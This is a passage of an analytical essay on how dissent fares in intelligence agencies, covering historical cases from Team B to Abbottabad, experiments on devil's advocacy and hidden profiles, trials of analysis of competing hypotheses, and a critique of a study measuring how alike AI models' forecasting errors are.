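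Writers on the failure disagree about what would have helped. Hanauer and Connell think that training in structured techniques would have given analysts tools to resist the conventional wisdom, but they doubt that more staff in the devil's advocate unit, however many, would have persuaded leaders so attached to their view. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024), an opinion article, argues against relying on "lone designated contrarians" at all. It proposes training every analyst and giving junior staff a protected channel to senior leaders. The channel seems the stronger proposal, because the sergeant's reasoning was already good and, even with more training, she would still have reported to the same lieutenant colonel.

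For the same reason, an AI assistant that wrote dozens of counterarguments for the understaffed unit would have been of limited help. By the unit head's account, two good papers had already gone to every senior decision maker. An assistant would have been more useful if it had connected his argument to her reports and shown both to the same reader.

The official account is still incomplete. The army's first inquiries left out how officers had handled intelligence since 2018 about Hamas's attack plans. Eyal Zamir, a later chief of staff, appointed a retired general to investigate their handling of it, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack*.

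### Team A and Team B, 1976

The dissenters of 1976 had no trouble being heard. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a competing assessment of Soviet strategic weapons. Colby put off the request, and the board asked again the following spring. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

There were three contests, on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. In each, the A team consisted of government analysts already working on that year's estimate, while Bush and a committee of the board chose the B team. Both teams saw the same classified material. The B teams on air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively with the A teams and attracted little attention.

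Nearly everything written about "Team B" concerns the third group, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, Paul Wolfowitz and Daniel Graham, who had tested devil's advocates for Colby. They wrote in their report that Bush and the board had picked people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. This makes the exercise a poor example of competitive analysis and closer to devil's advocacy, though by people who believed what they were arguing. When two teams disagree because one was chosen for its opinions, their disagreement reveals little about how ambiguous the evidence is.

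*Team B Intelligence Coups* (Mitchell, 2006) quotes a CIA historian who found that Team B dropped the agreed format and instead criticised the assumptions and methods behind a decade of estimates. Team B mainly argued that analysts had "substantially misperceived the motivations behind Soviet strategic programs" by counting weapons and paying too little attention to why Soviet leaders wanted them.

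Some of this was fair. Analysts did tend to assume that Soviet planners thought about nuclear war much as Americans did, and a Senate subcommittee that reviewed the episode in 1978 accepted part of the criticism. After the Cold War, former Soviet officers told American interviewers that their military had seriously prepared to fight a nuclear war. They also described political leaders who feared one much more than Team B had supposed.

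Team B's concrete forecasts did badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but only 235 were in service that year. The difference between aircraft built and aircraft in service can't explain a gap this large. Team B also described the Soviet economy as large and expanding, and expected a rapid military build-up. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976, the year Team B made its forecast.

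Team B's reasoning about submarines was worse. American analysts had found no sign that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound. Team B suggested that the navy might have deployed such a system anyway. A secret system could leave no trace, but analysts were at least as likely to find no trace if there was no system, so the lack of evidence should normally have made them less inclined to believe in one.

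Critics saw the exercise as advocacy from the start. Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, called the team a "kangaroo court of outside critics all picked from one point of view". Sidney Graybeal, a CIA official, compared the meetings to a high school football team playing professionals and recalled Pipes and Nitze ridiculing middle-ranking analysts. Stansfield Turner, who succeeded Bush, thought the CIA's analysts had hardened their position in self-defence. Members of the team also leaked its conclusions to the press before the exercise was over. Senator Gary Hart concluded that the exercise had "intimidated and stifled" more balanced estimates.

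Mitchell is also a critic and quotes mostly opponents. Pipes defended the exercise for years, arguing that the ordinary estimates already gave the benign interpretation and that the alternative deserved to be argued as strongly as possible. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who sat on the committee that reviewed the episode, said in 1978 that the team's view of Soviet aims had moved from heresy to respectability. Someone who thinks dissent is meant to shift an entrenched consensus could call that a success.

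I would put more weight on the forecasts, which were wrong in the same direction as the views for which Bush and the board had selected the team. The team's influence came from newspapers and from famous members who had no careers at the agency to protect, and it had little to do with whether the team was right.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In the autumn of 2002, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research and the Energy Department helped draft the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Both had a formal right to disagree in print, and both used it. The bureau is a small office that answers to the secretary of state, not to the CIA. The Energy Department could consult engineers who had worked on centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium.

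The main technical dispute was over aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of them, and the CIA and most other agencies believed they were for centrifuge rotors. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The tubes matched the 81-millimetre artillery rockets that Iraq already made. State Department analysts accepted Energy's technical judgment and added that the evidence as a whole did not make a compelling case for an active nuclear weapons programme.

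| | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? | Were the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and most other agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | Yes | Probably not |
| State | Not shown | Probably not |

The left-hand column largely explains why the dissent changed so little. The key judgments reported what agencies concluded, and only State disagreed with the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Energy rejected the most important piece of evidence but still agreed with the conclusion on other, weaker grounds, so the majority could count it as a supporter. If the drafters had first asked each agency which evidence it accepted, they would have seen that the government's own centrifuge experts did not believe the main argument.

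State's position was also hard to use. Its analysts declined to estimate when Iraq might get a nuclear bomb, because they saw no persuasive evidence of a programme to base a date on. This was careful, but officials preparing for a possible war could read it as "not proven" and disregard it. State largely agreed with the other agencies about chemical and biological weapons. Oren counts it among the services that were wrong about Iraq, which is correct for those weapons.

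Readers with the right clearances could see the dissent. The agencies wrote in the key judgments that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked, and directed readers to State's alternative view a few pages on. Energy's view of the tubes appeared in a parenthesis. State called the reports about African uranium "highly dubious", but this was harder to find because it was in a passage about the tubes.

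Few people seem to have read the 90-page document closely. In July 2003 a senior official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read its footnotes. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. The public had even less information, because officials wrote in the unclassified version that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without revealing that these included the Energy Department's.

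A quieter form of dissent had more effect. When Secretary of State Colin Powell was preparing his February 2003 speech to the United Nations, his department's analysts sent him lists of claims they considered weak, and his drafters removed or changed most of them. Powell kept the claim about the aluminium tubes, but told the Security Council that experts disagreed about them before siding with the majority. The analysts who changed the speech corrected particular sentences for a reader who needed the corrections and had not yet committed himself.

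After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. Energy had dissented because its specialists worked from their own knowledge of centrifuges. State agreed with Energy, but its analysts had relied on Energy's technical judgment, so their agreement added less than a second independent opinion would have. If both departments and the CIA had started from the same AI assistant's account of the tubes, there might have been no dissenting footnote.

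### The CIA Red Cell

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, created the Red Cell within two days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. He staffed it mainly with CIA analysts, choosing people "willing to take their analysis to a whole new zip code" (quoted in The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*). According to Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), Tenet wanted it to tell him "things that others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable.

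The director's backing protected the unit, and so did the CIA's description of its papers as meant to provoke thought, not as authoritative assessments. The unit could therefore publish ideas that would never have got through coordination between agencies. But because the papers did not claim authority, a busy official could find one interesting and do nothing about it.

The unit's report of 13 March 2003, on how the United States might exploit talk of exile for Saddam Hussein, is numbered 107. If the numbering began at one, the unit was writing about six papers a month. Two papers from 2010 became public through WikiLeaks. One examines what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The other considers how to keep up European support for the war in Afghanistan, and suggests that Afghan women would make effective messengers. The first reverses the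 reader's point of view, as a red cell is supposed to. The second is closer to public relations advice and questions very little.

The Red Cell's existence did not ensure that anyone challenged the most important assumption of its early years. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that agencies had been so sure that Iraq had weapons programmes that they had not used red teams, devil's advocates or similar methods to test the belief. The unit was a year old when the agencies wrote their Iraq estimate. An agency is least likely to ask for a challenge when it feels no doubt. Graham had this case in mind when he proposed artificial dissents for unanimous estimates.

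It is unclear whether the Red Cell still exists. Zenko described it as active in 2015, and the CIA says little about it in public. Its influence is also hard to judge, because the few papers outsiders have seen come without any record of who read them or what those readers did next.

### The compound in Abbottabad, 2011

By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there. Nobody had a clear photograph of him or a source who had seen him. Officials knew how badly a circumstantial case had misled them over Iraq, so they had several groups assess the evidence. One was a fresh team that Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, brought in shortly before the decision on whether to raid the compound.

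Before deciding whether to order the raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected compound, President Obama heard in person how widely the estimates that bin Laden was there differed. In *The Finish* (2012), the journalist Mark Bowden reports that the lead analyst put the chance at 95%, many others at about 80%, and some as low as 40% or even 30%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60%. When Obama asked why the estimates differed so much, Morell said that people had the same information but different experiences. Counterterrorism analysts had enjoyed a run of successes, while he had lived through the intelligence failure on Iraq.

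Obama responded that the odds were fifty-fifty. He later told Bowden that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty" without giving him more useful information.

This reaction is understandable, but a wide spread of estimates does not imply 50%, and treating it that way discards information. How to combine the estimates depends on what the estimators know. Four of the estimates were 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%. If all four people were weighing the same evidence, a simple average is a reasonable summary, and it comes to about 69%. If each had started at even odds and then seen separate, independent evidence, the president should multiply their odds, which gives about 76 to 1 (19 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.67), or nearly 99%. Morell's explanation strongly suggests that they were weighing the same evidence.

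Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser made a related argument in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015). When the president has to decide at once, the combined probability is what counts. The spread of estimates matters more when he can wait, because it may indicate how far new evidence would move the combined probability. If Obama would have ordered the raid at any probability above 40%, nearly all of the disagreement in the room was irrelevant to his choice, except as a reason to collect more intelligence first.

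He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there. A single outcome can't separate good calibration from luck, so this doesn't show that the analyst at 95% had judged the evidence better than the one at 40%. The dissent did reach him in a form he could compare with the majority view, but he then reduced the range of estimates to a 50-50 chance. This suggests that an agency reporting a spread should also explain where the spread comes from.

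### The removals of May 2025

Most of the protections discussed so far concern analysts who disagree with other analysts, but in 2025 an intelligence assessment contradicted the White House. President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime deportation law, on the ground that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. The National Intelligence Council judged in an April memorandum that the government probably was not directing the gang. The council recorded a partial dissent by FBI analysts, who thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

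In May Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said the removals were part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, and officials told Fox News that whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the firings, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

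The New York Times published emails in which Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for the document to be rewritten so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. Gabbard's supporters defended his requests as a legitimate demand for better context. Outsiders can't determine his motive from this record. But analysts elsewhere will have drawn their own conclusions about the risk of voicing doubts, and any doubts they keep to themselves will go unrecorded.

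### Why famous failures can't give a success rate

Cases like these are good evidence of how dissent fails. The failures include a sceptic controlling the appointment of the devil's advocate, a sergeant's evidence stopping at a lieutenant colonel, and a majority forming around a conclusion whose main support the experts rejected. Anyone designing a new procedure can check it against these failures. Because historians mostly study disasters, however, such cases are very poor evidence of how often dissent works.

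Suppose, with invented numbers, that adversaries prepare 100 surprise attacks over several decades and that a dissenter warns of every one. Leaders heed 80 of the warnings and move troops, and the adversaries call off those attacks. The other 20 attacks go ahead. Commissions of inquiry will find that an ignored warning preceded each of the 20, and readers of their reports will conclude that leaders never listen, although leaders heeded 80 of the 100 warnings.

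The leaders' own experience misleads them in the other direction. Suppose that, besides 100 warnings about real plans, dissenters issued 900 about attacks that nobody was planning. One warning in ten was then correct. But an attack that an adversary calls off looks just like one he never planned, so the leaders see 1,000 warnings followed by 20 attacks, a hit rate of 2%, and it seems reasonable to them to stop listening. The reported Passover alarm of 2023 may have been a correct warning about an attack that was then called off.

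The Israeli unit's historians propose judging it by whether it makes researchers compete harder over the interpretation, rather than by whether its assessments come true. This avoids punishing a devil's advocate for being wrong most of the time, as anyone arguing against a usually sound consensus will be. But it also makes failure hard to detect, since almost any unit can claim to have stimulated thought. To learn how often dissent helps, an agency would need a record of every challenge, including the forgotten ones, and of what the analysts believed before and after each.

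## Experiments on dissent without AI

Historians mostly study disasters, whereas experimenters can give the same problem to dozens of groups, put a dissenter in some of them and count every result. The experiments are less realistic, because in most of them people worked briefly on an invented problem and nobody's career depended on the answer.

### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

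Business researchers did much of the early work, comparing three ways of running a meeting. In a consensus group, members talk until they agree. In a devil's advocacy group, some members propose a plan and others attack it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also offer a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate. If the judgment were that country X is bluffing, the critics would have to criticize it and also write a rival assessment in which X intends to attack.

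David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in 1986. Their groups worked on a written business case, and judges rated the recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The first two methods scored higher than consensus on both measures, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

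In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) ran a similar comparison with middle managers, who used the methods more than once. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy again made better decisions than consensus groups but accepted them less willingly. This time, the two conflict methods performed equally well. With practice, the managers made better decisions, reacted better to the process and needed less time. Practice might therefore have met part of the objection Colby's managers raised in 1974, that many papers were too urgent for a formal challenge.

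Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members had produced individually. Groups using a conflict method did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

Researchers disagree about which conflict method is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy took longer than dialectical inquiry but led to better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk also favoured devil's advocacy, because groups that used it considered more alternatives and chose better recommendations. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and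 Simko (1991) favoured dialectical inquiry, which their participants enjoyed. But they had only two to four groups per method in each experiment, and they treated heavier spending on factories and research as the better result, although a company can overspend on both.

The evidence that some organised conflict is better than none is stronger. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged advice. But Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that these techniques also give a meeting more structure, which may produce some of the gain.

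### Assigned and authentic dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, wanted to know whether a devil's advocate does as much good as someone who actually disagrees, which is a harder test than improving on an unchallenged plan. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In one experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and thought they were discussing a personal injury case by computer, but the messages they received were preprogrammed. Each privately chose compensation for pain and suffering from eight bands, which rose in steps of $75,000 to a top band of over $525,000. All chose less than $150,000. Each participant saw two of the others agree with her. In some groups the remaining member, person B, argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others knew that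 the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a seemingly authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right. If the same happens in an intelligence office, a devil's advocate could leave analysts more attached to the prevailing view than before.

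One possible remedy is to give the role of devil's advocate to someone who believes the argument. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while the experimenters' accomplice typed dissent from a script. In one condition, she simply appeared to disagree. In the other three, she was asked to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. The participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

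Only the people who faced the apparently authentic dissenter came up with more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ measurably from one another. One of these advocates used the same words as the authentic dissenter, and the group knew she believed them, but asking her to play the part was enough to remove the benefit.

Nemeth offers two reasons. A dissenter who speaks up unprompted shows courage and conviction, which makes listeners wonder whether they are wrong. Listeners also have little reason to argue seriously with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot persuade her to change her position. Both reasons apply even when the role-player is sincere. The "authentic" dissenter was also reading from a script, an awkward detail of the design that still fits both reasons, because the effect depended on what listeners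 believed about her.

This result should worry an agency that wants to protect its dissenters by giving them a title. If the logistics specialist who expects X to attack becomes the official devil's advocate, her colleagues may take her less seriously than when she simply disagreed. Graham's idea of printing artificial dissents and labelling them as such has the same problem, because the label, though honest, may remove most of their effect.

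The dissent in both of Nemeth's experiments was scripted. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied real disagreement among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, while in others one member differed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how strongly each group preferred information that supported its favoured option. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent this bias. Confidence explained much of the difference, since people who are less sure of their choice have more reason to read the case against it.

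A devil's advocate may still be useful where disagreement already exists. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Over several decisions, this tendency fell in groups that had a devil's advocate and whose members had started with different preferences. Perhaps the role gave members who already had doubts an excuse to voice them. If so, it would help little in an office where no one has doubts.

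In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth also argues that even a mistaken dissenter frees other people to think, because a majority draws its power from being unanimous. But her experiments counted thoughts and solutions, and an analyst who thinks of nine explanations for X's build-up is not necessarily closer to the right one than a colleague who thinks of three.

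### Hidden profiles

To test whether dissent makes groups more accurate, psychologists need a problem with a correct answer that no member can find alone, which they call a hidden profile. The facts everyone knows point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining those facts with others that each member alone holds. In the case of country X, every analyst might have read the cabinet source's report that the president does not want war, while only one knows about the fuel depot, another about the cancelled leave and a third about the blood drive.

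In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' version, an airline is hiring a pilot. There are four candidates, each with ten good or bad attributes, and three committee members, X, Y and Z.

| | All three know | Only X knows | Only Y knows | Only Z knows | Each member sees | The group holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 1 good, 3 bad | 2 good | 2 good | 2 good | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |
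| Candidates A, B and D (each) | 4 good | 2 bad | 2 bad | 2 bad | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

C is clearly the best candidate, but he looks like the worst to each member, who sees only some of the facts. In trials of the material, 87% of people who saw all the facts chose him, compared with 11% of people who saw one member's share.

Groups are bad at this kind of task. When Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced it in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option if every member had all the information, but only 18% did if the information was divided among them. Members tend to compare preferences and settle on the most popular one. When they discuss facts, they spend more time on the ones everybody knows, partly because any member can bring those up, while only one can bring up a fact nobody else knows.

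Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but groups designed to start out divided succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups designed to agree. But they had tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, and members often did not form the intended preferences. By a later estimate, at most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended mix of opinions.

To avoid this problem, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 447 students (before exclusions) each study their own share of the facts and name a favourite. The researchers then used these choices to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

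| Preferences before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

So disagreement helped even when everyone started out wrong. This supports Nemeth, but the evidence is weak. If one more of the unanimous groups had chosen C, the difference between 7% and 26% would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect of having one member who was right is much larger and better supported. It still calls for some caution, because people who picked C despite misleading facts may have differed from the others in ways that also made them more useful in a discussion.

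Video recordings of the meetings show how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. They also spent a smaller share of their time repeating facts that everybody knew or that suited the speaker. As a result, more of C's merits came up, even in groups where nobody was arguing for him. Four of the 28 unanimous groups mentioned no facts about C, and one of these mentioned no facts about anyone, ending its discussion after members compared preferences and found that they agreed.

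Groups chose the right person about equally often whether one member disagreed with the other two (44%) or all three favoured different people (43%). In an earlier study by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups with three different preferences did far better than the rest, but there were only three options, so one member of each of those groups always favoured the right one.

Assigned dissent can also help with hidden profiles. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more emotional conflict.

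The lesson for a team whose members hold different reports is to find out what each person thinks before the meeting. A shared briefing from a chief or an AI assistant could lead members to agree when they would otherwise have disagreed, cutting short the discussion that brings out facts only some of them have. A briefing that contained everyone's facts would avoid this problem, but someone would have to know which facts to include.

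### Seeing other people's estimates

People can influence one another without discussion. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students sat in groups of twelve, gave five successive estimates for each question and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw the group's average and some saw everyone's estimates.

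When students saw the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the average did not become reliably more accurate. As the range narrowed, the true value tended to end up towards its edge or outside it, so an outsider who used the range as a guide to the truth was more likely to be misled. The students also became more confident.

Simon Farrell wrote in a reply that same year that the individual students had become more accurate. This follows mathematically when a group's estimates move closer together and their average stays the same.

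In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran experiments in which people saw the estimates of a few neighbours in a network. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's average improved, because people who started close to the truth revised their answers less and pulled the others towards them. When one person sat at the centre and everyone else saw that person's answer, the group's average was more likely to get worse. An AI assistant that every analyst consults would be in a similar central position, although a well-informed person at the centre can also pull a group towards the truth.

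For *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018), Joaquin Navajas and colleagues questioned an audience of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers. Group members could give reasons, which the Zurich students could not, and the groups did not hear one another. An agency could copy this fairly easily by having several small teams argue separately and then combining their conclusions.

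In all three experiments, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw anyone else's, so the benefits came from people who already had something to contribute. The results may be too optimistic for analysts who start with someone else's answer.

### Trials of analysts' own techniques

Agencies have put more faith in structured techniques than in dissenters. They have particularly trusted analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts use a grid to compare possible explanations with reports. A 2009 US government handbook called ACH "highly effective" for large amounts of data but cited no evidence for this.

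In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) object to how the grid is scored. The analyst rates how well each report fits each explanation, from −2 to 2, but then adds up only the negative ratings. Suppose four reports strongly fit an attack by country X and a fifth strongly contradicts it. The attack scores −2. A bluff that slightly fits one of the four, is neutral on the other three and mildly conflicts with the fifth scores −1. The method ranks the bluff as more likely because it ignores the four reports that support an attack.

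The method also has no step for considering how likely each explanation was before the reports came in. Dhami et al. (2019) note that when some explanations start out much more likely than others, the method's results therefore depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. This is normal in warning, since most military build-ups don't end in an attack.

Mandel and colleagues tested the technique on fifty British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, had just taken their organisation's course in ACH and used it on the task. The others could reason as they liked and took the course afterwards. All had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up and how common twelve traits were in each, such as speaking a certain language. Assuming the traits are independent within a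 tribe, the correct probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

Neither group estimated the probabilities well. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, while random numbers would have been off by 33. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups ran from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 against, so the difference could be due to chance. The result is compatible with a small benefit from ACH on this task, but not a large one.

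Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But their probabilities were no more accurate. They may have identified the best evidence and then lost the benefit by adding up the scores as instructed.

Simple arithmetic did more for accuracy than the training. If an analyst gives probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, subtracting five points from each makes them add up to 100%. Correcting everyone's answers this way cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the fifty corrected answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging was noise cancelling out, since random numbers improved by a similar amount. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it could not do for random numbers. Averaging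 the answers of only two or three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error.

Defenders of ACH could fairly reply that this experiment tested mental arithmetic. The experimenters supplied all four hypotheses and exact frequencies, and they told the analysts to assume that the man was telling the truth. Real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, and someone may be trying to deceive them. If the grid helps by making an analyst write down an explanation she would otherwise have ignored, this experiment could not have detected that benefit. It is good evidence against using ACH to work out probabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether ACH keeps analysts from dropping minority hypotheses.

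Other evidence on ACH is thin. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Lehner and others in which ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) among non-analysts but had no effect on analysts. They also reject a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart that called ACH effective, arguing that the studies it relied on were too small or lacked proper comparison groups.

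In 2016 Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce of RAND, an American research institute, reviewed structured techniques more broadly. They found that US agencies had no systematic way to check whether the techniques worked. In a small sample of intelligence products, those that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. This is encouraging for alternative analysis, but analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many plausible answers, and considering a wider range of outcomes does not necessarily make a forecast more accurate.

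### From students to career analysts

The results for managers are mostly reassuring. Schweiger and colleagues found the same advantage for conflict methods among managers as among students, and real disagreement worked better than a devil's advocate in a sample of working adults. But Lehner's results suggest that not everything carries over. Even the fifty British analysts were mostly beginners, with an average of 14 months in the job. Someone who has followed one country for twenty years might respond differently, because she has more knowledge to draw on and more of her reputation tied to her past judgments.

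The tasks differ from intelligence work in ways that probably make dissent look more effective than it would be there. The students hiring a pilot knew that one candidate was clearly best and that each of them held facts the others lacked, so they had good reason to keep talking. Analysts rarely know either, and secrecy rules may stop them from sharing the missing fact. The students also had equal rank. The Israeli sergeant who matched a Hamas exercise to its attack plan had better evidence than most people in these experiments, but she had to convince a lieutenant colonel. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) later put three seniors and one junior in each group, but it tested an AI system that voices the dissent.

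Rank could also make authentic dissent more influential in an agency than in a laboratory. If listeners respond to courage, as Nemeth thinks, they should respond more strongly to someone risking a promotion than to a stranger behind a partition. An agency might then have fewer dissenters than a laboratory, each with more influence, and experiments on students can't show which effect is larger.

Short experiments also don't show what happens when people have to keep working together. Lower acceptance of a decision and more emotional conflict matter little to students who will never meet again, but an analyst who attacks a colleague's draft may need her agreement on his own the following week. The managers in Schweiger and colleagues' study became more comfortable with the conflict methods as they used them, so analysts might adapt too if they get enough practice before an urgent question arrives.

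## Measurements of how alike different models are

An agency that doesn't want every analyst consulting the same model could buy models from three companies, but it would get three independent opinions only if the models made different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested this on three models of the 2024 generation, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of judgments, the three models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones.

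Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but dropping the 154 questions on which all three models were confident and right hardly changed the correlation (0.78). All three also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Two forecasters with nothing in common can have an even higher correlation, so the correlation doesn't support Spiro's conclusion that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

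### Unrelated forecasters whose errors correlate

Here are two forecasters who know nothing and never look at each other's work.

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55% | 55% | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 45% | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 55% | 45% | +0.55 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0 | 45% | 55% | +0.45 | +0.55 |

The two forecasters agree on two questions and differ on the other two, so their forecasts have a correlation of zero. Their errors have a correlation of 0.99 because both are measured against the same outcomes. Both forecasters are about half a point too low whenever the event happens and half a point too high whenever it doesn't.

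The problem remains when the forecasters have some skill. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters give an average probability of 64.5% to those that do and 35.5% to those that don't, each with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 19 points. Their errors have a correlation of 0.78, and their Brier score is 0.16. These figures are very close to what Spiro found for the models (Claude Sonnet scored 0.161), even though the two forecasters share no misconception.

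The figure of 1.2 is still arithmetically correct. Averaging forecasters like these helps little because it can't remove the unpredictability of the outcome. But the agency couldn't fix that by buying models that reason differently, so the figure is a poor guide to whether the models reason alike.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from an earlier paper, not from people answering these questions. A fair comparison would need individual forecasts on the same 568 questions from people who had the same information as the models and were about as accurate and cautious. Metaculus's community forecast was far more accurate (0.084) than any of the models, but it can't be used here because it already combines many people's forecasts. A partial check that requires no human forecasts is to calculate the correlation separately for the events that happened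 and the events that didn't, which removes the shared outcome. Both correlations would be zero for the two skilled forecasters above.

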